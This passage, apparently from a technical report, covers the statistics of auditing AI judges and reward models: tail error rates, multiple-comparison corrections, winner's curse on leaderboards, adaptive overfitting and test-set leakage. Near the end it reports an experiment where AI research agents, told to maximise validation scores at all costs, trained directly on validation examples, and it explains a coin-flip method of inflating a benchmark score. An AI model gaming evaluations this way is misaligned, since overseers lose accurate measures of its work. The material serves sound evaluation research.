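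The auditor will typically see about 17 subjects with no errors and one or two that look alarming. A subject with no errors in 20 labels could still have an error rate of up to 14%, so the 17 clean subjects are not much more trustworthy than the alarming ones. This pattern is therefore not a good reason to decide that the judge is bad at chemistry, for example, and start collecting chemistry data.

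Ignoring the worst category would be a mistake too. If the judge made errors on 20% of chemistry responses, a sample of 20 would include at least two errors 93% of the time. The auditor should treat a high error count as a reason to label more chemistry responses. Among 100 new ones, a 2% error rate would produce about two errors and a 20% rate about 20, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart.

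*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to establish differences between judges when categories are small. It compares how often people and AI judges that listen to recordings noticed deliberately damaged clips, across 48 categories with at most eight clips each. Intervals that ignored the pairing of results by clip suggested a difference in seven categories, but an exact McNemar test confirmed only two. In those two, people noticed the damage in all eight clips and the AI judge noticed it in none.

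An 8–0 split, the most extreme result possible on eight clips, has a p-value of 0.8%. A Bonferroni correction for 48 categories requires a p-value below 0.1%, so no result on eight clips could pass. The paper sensibly treats its two significant categories as hypotheses to confirm. A large difference could easily have gone unnoticed in the other 46, so the lack of a significant result there doesn't show that the AI judge is fine.

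### How comparisons multiply

Comparing 20 judges on three definitions of the tail and 25 subjects involves 1,500 error rates and 14,250 pairwise comparisons between judges. If all the judges were equally good and every test had a 5% false-alarm rate, more than 700 of these comparisons would, on average, be significant by chance.

With the Bonferroni correction, the required sample grows only slowly with the number of tests. Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes 2,300 labels per judge for one comparison, 6,000 for 190 and about 8,900 for 14,250. Categories add many more labels, because each one needs its own 8,900 per judge. For 20 judges and 25 subjects, that makes more than four million labels for a single definition of the tail.

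The best way to reduce the number of labels needed is to make fewer comparisons. A developer who only wants to know whether any of 19 new judges beats the current one needs 19 comparisons instead of 190, and about 4,400 labels per judge instead of 6,000. The auditor has to write down the list of comparisons before seeing the results. The list should also include comparisons that someone made but didn't report, because each could have produced a false alarm.

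*Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests ways of reducing bias in AI judges, acknowledges this problem. It reports seven McNemar tests on 400 items without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and none of the methods worked, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30%. The true number of comparisons is probably higher, because several of the tests compare a judge's ordinary set-up with whichever method had performed best for that judge.

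The choice of test can also add a hidden comparison. In one case that Kotawala examined, two language models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate McNemar test gave a p-value of 4.9%, and the exact test gave 5.4%. An auditor who ran both and reported only the significant one would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

### Corrections for many comparisons

Bonferroni holds every comparison to the same strict threshold. Holm's method also keeps the chance of even one false claim to at most 5%, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, m. If it is at or below that threshold, the auditor compares the next with 5%/(m − 1), then the next with 5%/(m − 2), and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

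The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the average share of false claims among the accepted ones to at most 5%. With m comparisons, the auditor finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/m, and accepts the k claims with the smallest p-values. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons that share a judge are not independent.

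For example, suppose an auditor compares five new judges with the current one and gets these p-values:

| New judge | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1.1% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| C | 1.8% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| D | 4.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| E | 20% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Without a correction, four judges appear to differ from the current one. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

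Holm's correction suits a short list of claims when one false claim could do serious harm, such as when people will use the results to decide whether to replace the judge used in training. *LLMAdBench* uses it for families of McNemar tests. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many categories, when people will label more responses in each category it picks out and a few false leads do little harm.

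These corrections change the conclusions less when the differences are large. Eleven of Kotawala's 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and a Bonferroni correction raised that number to 14. The original 11 already included every gap of 2 points or less, and all but one of the gaps above 5 points remained large enough to detect at that power after the correction.

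Neither Holm nor Benjamini–Hochberg corrects the measured rates. If judge A passes, its advantage over the current judge still looks larger than it is, because a lucky sample made it more likely to pass.

Simultaneous intervals are more useful when the developer needs the rates themselves. For 20 judges, the auditor can calculate a 99.75% interval for each instead of a 95% one, so that the chance of even one interval missing its true rate is at most 5%. The developer can then pick any judge for any reason, and that judge's interval is still valid. Simultaneous intervals are wider, however. For a judge with four errors in 500 labels, the ordinary exact interval runs from 0.2% to 2.0% and the simultaneous one from 0.1% to 2.9%.

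### A fresh confirmation sample

Drawing a new sample from the winner's tail removes the winner's curse. The developer uses the first sample only to choose a judge, then reports the error rate on the new sample. Luck in the first sample doesn't carry over, so the ordinary interval is valid again. Choosing one of 20 judges with 500 labels each, then comparing it with the current judge on 2,300 new labels each, takes 14,600 labels in total, while testing every pair with Bonferroni would take 120,000.

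This plan is weakest at the first step, because if one judge has a 1% error rate and the rest have 2%, the developer will often carry forward the wrong one. Carrying forward the five judges with the fewest errors, along with any tied for fifth place, keeps the better judge about 90% of the time. Comparing five finalists involves ten pairs and takes about 3,900 new labels for each finalist, which raises the total to about 30,000. The winner of that round is again the best of several, so its measured rate needs a simultaneous interval or another new sample.

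Using a new sample doesn't remove the winner's curse if the estimates themselves are biased, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They study decisions such as which city to send a refugee to, where researchers often use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under a different choice. In their simulation, no way of assigning refugees could improve employment, but a published method reported gains of about 60% because it chose the placements for which the model was too optimistic.

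Gold labels can cause the same problem. Suppose one candidate has a true error rate of 3%, but labellers accept two-thirds of its errors because these involve polished, false citations that also fool people. Its measured rate is about 1% in both the first and second samples. Confirmation by the same labellers makes the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. A developer comparing many judges is especially likely to choose such a judge, so the confirmation labels should come from experts or from labellers with better sources.

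### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards for language models, using 14 benchmarks that covered tasks such as fixing software, customer service and following instructions. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, had 500 software problems and 173 entries, with the top two tied at 79.2%.

Their method uses the bootstrap to repeat the selection many times. From N tasks, they draw a smaller number m with replacement, rank the models on those tasks, and record how far the winner's score in the draw exceeds the same model's score on all N tasks. The estimated bias is

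√(m/N) × (average excess over 5,000 draws).

For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268 and the square root of 268/500 is 0.73. The square root is needed because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. Drawing all 500 tasks would tend to preserve small gaps between models that may be due to luck. In a smaller draw, the noise is larger relative to those gaps, so closely matched models change rank more often, as they would on a new set of tasks.

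The correction lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the leaders' score by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

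To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. This is good evidence that the bias is real and that the correction removes most of it on average. Results varied by benchmark. On the 50-task instruction test, the correction reduced the overestimate from 7.8 points to 3.2, while on an airline customer-service test it overcorrected by 1.6 points.

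In a simulation with two models, the winner's curse matters when their true success rates are close. If the rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winner on 500 tasks scores about 1.2 points above its true rate on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the bias is less than 0.01 points, but the method doesn't shrink its correction enough and still subtracts about 0.18 points.

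Xu and colleagues studied the average scores of language models, so the size of their corrections doesn't apply to judges' tails. A 0.9-point correction barely changes a score of 79.2%. For 20 judges with a 2% tail error rate, the winner's curse is about 1.1 points, more than half the rate the auditor wants to measure. The method may also work poorly for rare errors, because the bootstrap can't show that a judge with no errors in its sample was lucky. Each judge also has its own tail, whereas every model on a leaderboard attempts the same tasks.

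### Naming a set of judges instead of a winner

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues gave each entry a range of ranks covering the middle 80% of its draws. They then grouped entries from the top down as long as their ranges had a rank in common. The top group contained 13 of the 173 entries.

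The size of the top group depends heavily on two choices. With ranges covering 99% of the draws, the group grows to 29. When the researchers let problems from the same software repository vary together, it shrinks to four, although 12 repositories are too few for a reliable answer. In each case, the data don't identify a single best entry.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, is a more formal version. *DeepVol* (2022), which compares 16 ways of forecasting financial volatility, describes the procedure. The researcher tests the hypothesis that all the candidates are equally good, removes the worst one if the test rejects it, and repeats until the test no longer does. The remaining candidates are meant to include the best ones with a stated probability, such as 95%.

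If several judges are tied for best, that guarantee can mean two things. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025) uses sets in which each of the best judges has at least the stated chance of being included. A stronger guarantee is that the set includes all of them together with that probability, but this may require a much larger set. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the stronger guarantee to hold simultaneously over all sample sizes, which suits an auditor who watches the results as labels arrive.

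With few labels, there will be many judges that the auditor can't rule out as the best. Suppose that, of 20 judges, the one with the fewest errors makes five in 500 labels. With a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs, another judge would need about 26 errors, a measured rate of 5.2%, before the auditor could rule it out. Unless every other judge did that badly, the 10,000 labels the developer paid for would not support naming the judge with five errors as the winner.

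The developer can also use other information to choose from the set, since judges with similar tail error rates may differ in cost, speed or results on the subjects that matter most. In the training experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models from the same family as the policy gave much better results than their benchmark scores suggested, which could be a reason to choose a judge from that family. If nothing else separates the judges, the one with the fewest errors is still the best guess, but the developer should estimate its error rate from a fresh sample.

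Candidate judges can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally good or interchangeable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses both confidence intervals and McNemar's test to count how many of 49 alternative models can't be distinguished from a reference model. Neither method would distinguish two judges that each made ten errors on completely different responses. If one judge's errors were on medical doses and the other's on legal citations, the choice between them would matter a great deal for a medical chatbot.

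Judges in the set should also meet an absolute standard, because 20 bad judges can be indistinguishable from one another. A developer could use simultaneous intervals for this, accepting a judge only if the upper end of its interval is below a fixed limit. With 500 labels per judge and a limit of 5%, every judge with 11 or fewer errors would pass. A judge with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 70% of the time.

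## Reusing one evaluation set to choose reward models

Developers usually test a judge on a labelled evaluation set, look at what it got wrong, change its training data or instructions, and test the new version on the same set. After a few months, earlier results on that set have shaped many of the judge's features, so its measured error rate may be too low. This is called adaptive overfitting. It adds to the winner's curse, which affects judges even when developers finish all of them before testing any.

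### Fixed and adaptive candidates

Suppose a developer finishes k judges before anyone labels the n responses in the evaluation set. For each judge, the chance that the measured and true error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to at least one of the k judges is at most k times as large. Setting that total to δ, the acceptable risk, gives

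ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 5,000 labels and a 5% risk, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one judge and 2.6 for 20. The margin depends on the number of judges only through a logarithm, so testing many fixed judges reduces precision only slightly.

Suppose the developer tests 20 judges in turn and learns only whether each one passed. The design of each judge can depend on all the earlier results, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of passes and failures. Each sequence could lead to a different final judge, and any of these judges might do well on this evaluation set by chance. The margin therefore has to cover a million possible judges instead of 20, which raises it to 4.2 points. If the developer sees exact error counts instead, each result has 5,001 possible values and the margin rises to 13 points.

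Mania, Miller and colleagues explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that, with n test examples, the possible error is of order √(log k/n) for k fixed candidates but can reach the order of √(k/n) for adaptive ones. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 increases the possible error by about a fifth if the candidates are fixed, but more than triples it in the adaptive worst case.

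### Beating a test set with coin flips

The worst case is possible. Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 pairs of responses, and a website reports the accuracy of any list of picks that someone submits. A participant can score about 76% without reading any of the pairs.

The participant first submits 500 lists of random picks. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. About 250 lists score above 50%, and these average 51.3%.

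The participant keeps those 250 lists and takes a majority vote on each pair. Each list is right on slightly more than half of the pairs, and because the lists are independent, their mistakes tend to cancel out. The majority vote gets about 65.5% of the pairs right. The participant can also use the other 250 lists by reversing all their picks, which raises the accuracy to 71%. Giving more weight to the lists whose accuracy is furthest from 50% raises it to 76%.

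With k random lists and n pairs, the weighted vote's expected accuracy is about

Φ(√(k/n)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. When k is much smaller than n, this is close to 0.5 + 0.4√(k/n), so the error grows at the worst-case rate. The participant has learned nothing that would help with new pairs, where the accuracy is still 50%.

The best of the 500 random lists would score only about 54.8%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. Combining the lists by weighted vote inflates the score far more, even though only the final submission depends on earlier results. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that such a vote is the best possible method among those that treat each question separately.

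They also showed that overfitting is harder when each question has more possible answers. On ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, their best method gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, even with a good existing model to help. Pairwise judges don't have this protection, because each pair has only two possible answers.

Developers average several reward models, and they may choose the ones that scored well on the evaluation set. Reward models share many of their mistakes, so averaging them should cause much less overfitting than averaging random lists of coin flips.

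### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of these methods reduce overfitting by limiting what the developer learns from each test.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. The developer can see a training set, while a program keeps the evaluation set (the holdout) hidden. When the developer asks for a judge's error rate, the program compares the rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, it returns the training-set rate, which reveals very little about the evaluation set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the evaluation-set rate with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out individual labels from the answers.

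According to Feldman and colleagues, this kind of method reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. Ignoring constants, that error falls from 14 points to 4.5 for 100 adaptive tests on 5,000 labels, and from 45 to 8 for 1,000 tests. The guarantee covers the answers to all the tests, but the noise can easily hide a difference between rare error rates. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, for instance, the developer will struggle to tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate.

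Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in the same year, for machine learning competitions. It reveals a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Otherwise, the participant learns only that it didn't. This would defeat the coin-flip method. Of 500 random lists, only about seven would set a new record even if any improvement counted, and the participant couldn't tell which of the others had scored above 50%.

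The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. The error bound grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, so even thousands of submissions add little to it. But the bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, n, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for the error of an ordinary estimate.

### Old benchmarks after years of reuse

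*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, traces the practice of ranking models on shared datasets to the 1980s. Researchers have therefore had decades to overfit to these datasets, usually with access to exact scores and no safeguard against overfitting, yet most studies find little sign of it.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection procedures. Models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, even though newer models had had more opportunity to overfit. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They attribute most of the drop to small differences between the old and new images. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026),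 in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a study that compared public and final rankings in more than 100 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The models kept their order, but their accuracy fell by several points. This is more reassuring for a developer choosing between judges than for an auditor who has to report an error rate.

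Part of the explanation is that models tend to make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, testing the second adds little chance of a misleading result.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" calculates how many models, if chosen without using test results, could be evaluated on the ImageNet test set with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of its true value. The standard calculation allows 257,397 models, and accounting for the similarity between models allows about four times as many. The paper also proves a bound for models chosen in response to earlier test results, but that bound helps only if the judges a developer might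 build are similar enough to one another.

### Research agents with short prompts and one-bit feedback

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that most successful methods are simple to describe. A short description can't hold many details of a particular evaluation set, so if someone can rebuild a good model from one without seeing the evaluation set, the model's performance probably doesn't depend on those details.

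The experiment used AI research agents because an agent can start again with no memory of earlier results. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text and reward modelling. For reward modelling, the agents used a small language model, GPT-2, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. This dataset was split into 160,000 training pairs, 5,000 validation pairs for comparing versions, and 5,000 holdout pairs that the agents never saw.

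An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed the training code, trained a model and received its validation score. Whenever the score improved, another agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens. A "reproducer" agent then tried to rebuild the model using only this summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements, including all four in reward modelling, the rebuilt model's validation result was within 5% of the original's or better.

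The reward modelling result is weaker than it looks, because a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred would pass the 5% test against the explorer's first reward model. The measure was log-loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the response people preferred. The 50% model has a log-loss of 0.693, only 3% higher than the first reward model's 0.672 on the holdout pairs.

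The formal guarantee from short prompts is also loose. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token limit gives a margin of about 20 points. The experiment is therefore evidence that little overfitting occurred in these runs, but it does not prove that short prompts prevent overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues got a tighter guarantee by limiting what the explorer could see. In this version of the Ladder, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is one bit of information. It still found models at least as good as those it found with full scores, on all eight datasets. The researchers allowed at most T = 50 tests and stopped after seven improvements. The first test always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories up to the jth improvement is at most

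N = C(T − 1, j − 1).

This is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. Dividing a 5% risk equally among the seven gives a margin of

√(ln(280N) / 2n),

or 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh when n is 5,000. The limits on tests and improvements have to be set in advance. The guarantee also requires each example's loss to lie between 0 and 1, so it covers the five classification tasks but not the reward models, whose log-loss has no upper limit.

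The researchers also tried to cause overfitting by telling the agents to maximise validation performance at all costs and giving them the validation examples. For several tasks, they also used fewer validation examples or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Agents had trained directly on the validation examples, including in reward modelling.

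Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. So asking someone else to rebuild a judge from a short description is a useful check for severe overfitting of average performance. It is much less practical for a tail error rate, because estimating a 2% rate to within 5% of its value takes about 75,000 labels.

### Tuning and self-improvement

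Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of using the test set to choose training settings. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings. They picked the combination that did best on the test set and the one that did best on a separate validation set, then compared the test accuracy of the two.

Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they chose the same combination. The eight model types kept the same ranking on three tasks, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the others.

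The researchers conclude that people should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report doing so. But they chose all 30 combinations at random, so no combination depended on an earlier result. The experiment therefore measures the winner's curse among fixed candidates and provides little evidence about a developer who studies each failure before making the next change.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two automated methods to search for better prompts for 11 language models answering mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average. However, the reference weights every prompt on the final shortlist nearly equally, so a prompt that really is better than the others will also score above it.

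Their other results help separate the two effects. They also chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The winner still beat the reference by 0.1 to 2.3 points, and its margin was 0.7 to 0.9 points smaller than the original in each of the four combinations of subject and search method. Reusing the questions to choose from the shortlist therefore probably accounts for less than one point of the original margin.

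*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found much more inflation with small evaluation sets. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, handling bank customers' requests or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on the same evaluation set, and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured the true gains on a separate set of 600 questions.

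With 16 questions in the evaluation set, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one case, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while the accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Hu and Tang also describe a possible side effect they call lock-in. If a version gets a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, so the loop may reject real improvements. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably produce better results, and some did worse than keeping the highest scorer.

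### Rare errors in a reused set

All of these experiments measured average performance. An auditor who uses 5,000 responses to estimate the error rate among the 1% a judge scores highest has only 50 relevant labels. The one-bit margins are then ten times as wide as with 5,000 labels, at 24 points after the first improvement and 47 after the seventh.

Those margins are too pessimistic for rare errors, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter version based on the binomial distribution. If p̂ is the measured error rate, the interval contains every rate q for which

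n × [p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln(280N).

The table applies this to a judge with a measured tail error rate of 2%. The first limit is the upper end of the ordinary exact interval, which applies when the judge doesn't depend on earlier results from the set.

| Labels in the tail | Errors found | Upper limit, judge fixed in advance | Upper limit after one improvement | Upper limit after seven |
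|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 11% | 16% | 41% |
| 500 | 10 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

With 50 labels, the limits are too high to be useful even for a fixed judge. With 500, a developer who tolerates an error rate of up to 5% could accept the judge after the first improvement, but not after the seventh. These limits are for the worst case, so the true rate will usually be much closer to 2%.

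One-bit feedback also quickly stops being informative when errors are rare. A judge with a true tail error rate of 2% has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 labels. Once a judge has made no errors, no later judge can score better on those labels, so the developer gets the same answer every time.

Hu and Tang's results suggest that a reused tail sample could be quite misleading. Their smallest evaluation set has 16 questions, which gives a standard error equal to 25% of the error rate for a judge that is wrong half the time. For a judge with a 2% tail error rate, 500 labels give a slightly larger relative standard error, 31%. Matching the relative precision of 256 questions would take about 12,500 tail labels.

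Similarity between judges may not help much either. Two judges with 2% error rates and completely independent errors are both right or both wrong on 96% of responses. If they share half their errors, that figure rises only to 98%. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that two judges make the same rare mistakes.

### Repairing the known errors

A developer learns much more from looking at individual errors than from an error rate. Suppose people label 500 responses from the hypothetical judge's tail and find ten serious errors. The developer studies all ten, adds similar examples to the training data, and trains a judge that gets all 500 right.

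If the repair also fixed a quarter of the serious errors that weren't in the sample, the true rate has fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%. The judge now makes no errors on the old set, so an auditor using the rule of three would report an upper limit of 0.6%. If the 500 responses were a new random sample, a judge with a 1.5% error rate would have only a 0.05% chance of getting them all right. A perfect score is likely here only because the developer repaired the errors in this sample.

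The set becomes even less representative after training. Suppose the original 2.0% consisted of 1.5% wrong doses and 0.5% false citations. A sample of 500 would contain an average of 7.5 wrong doses and 2.5 false citations, and there is an 8% chance that it would contain no false citations. A developer who eliminates only the more common fault would leave a tail error rate of 0.5% for the old policy.

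The new judge still rewards false citations, so a policy trained against it will write more of them. If training multiplies their odds by 20, as in the earlier example of a fault with a fixed bonus, 9% of the new policy's corresponding responses will contain one. The old set can't reveal this increase, because the old policy wrote the responses in it. Each cycle of repair and training therefore leaves a larger share of errors that the set can't detect.

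Known errors are still worth keeping as a regression test, which checks that old faults haven't returned. But passing this test can't be used to estimate the judge's tail error rate, even if the developer keeps adding newly discovered errors, because these errors, like a red team's examples, aren't a random sample of the tail.

### Leaked evaluation data

Leakage occurs when evaluation data get into a judge's training data. It can inflate a judge's score on its first test, whereas adaptive overfitting requires earlier results to influence the judge. Limiting the number of tests or reporting only one bit therefore does not address leakage.

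Preference data can overlap with public benchmarks because both often draw prompts from the same sources. In 2024, for example, Skywork reissued a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs after removing nearly 5,000 whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Overlapping prompts don't necessarily reveal the right answers, so the problem is more serious if the training data also contain the benchmark's responses and labels.

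Suppose a third of the responses in a tail sample appeared in the training data with the correct verdicts, and the judge memorised all of them. A true error rate of 2.0% would then appear as 1.3%. If the auditor knows which responses leaked, the simplest solution is to remove them. Comparing the error rates on the leaked responses and the rest can also suggest whether the judge memorised anything, but with ten errors in 500 labels the comparison would be very imprecise.

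Memorisation could also have affected the research-agent experiment, because the language model behind the agents may have seen public datasets during training. Bertran and colleagues argue against a large effect because their explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers without a summary did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out memorisation and that datasets collected after the model's training would be a better test.

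### Limits, coarse feedback and new labels

To limit the harm from reusing an evaluation set, a developer can run fewer tests, reveal less about the results of each one, keep a separate set unused until the final evaluation, or collect new responses. These methods address different problems.

| Remedy | Adaptive overfitting | Leakage | Errors of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests | Reduces it | No help | No help |
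| One-bit feedback | Reduces it, especially when improvements are few | No help | No help |
| Sealed set of old responses | Prevents it for one use | Prevents it if the data stayed private | No help |
| New prompts and responses from the current policy | Prevents it for each new set | Prevents it | Includes them |

Cutting the number of tests from 100 to ten reduces the worst-case error by a factor of about three. A limit on the number of tests has to count every informal look at the data, and reading the individual errors reduces the evaluation set's value far more than seeing one score does.

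Coarser feedback allows more tests with the same protection. If the developer sees the exact number of errors on 500 responses after each of three tests, there are 501³, or about 126 million, possibilities for the fourth judge. If the developer sees only whether each judge is an improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories of 50 tests in which the seventh improvement comes on the last test. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, this protection barely reduced performance, but a developer who sees only "no improvement" gets no help working out what went wrong.

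Like a fresh confirmation sample, a sealed set gives a valid ordinary interval for the judge the developer finally chooses. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on just 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, though 5.7 points was still as large as many of the gains. At a 2% tail error rate, 64 labels would contain only about one error on average, so an auditor would need a much larger sealed set.

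A sealed evaluation set can be used for only one decision, because if the judge fails and the developer changes it in response, the set has become part of development. The responses in the set also become outdated when the policy changes. An auditor can reduce this problem by sealing the prompts instead of the responses. When the final judge and policy are ready, the policy answers the sealed prompts, the judge scores the answers, and people label the ones in the tail.

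New responses from the current policy are the best basis for estimating a tail error rate, but they require a lot of scoring and labeling. Labeling 500 responses from the top 1% requires the judge to score 50,000, and repeating this for ten versions of the judge would take 5,000 labels. New responses may also improve the measurement without improving the judge. When Hu and Tang drew a new evaluation set in every round, the final gain was no higher, although they tried this in only one setting with three runs.

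A developer can reduce labelling costs by using the old set for everyday work and collecting new labels only just before a judge is used to train a policy and again after training has changed that policy. The auditor reports the error rate before the developer sees any individual errors. The developer can then use the labelled responses to improve the next judge, which the auditor measures on a new sample.
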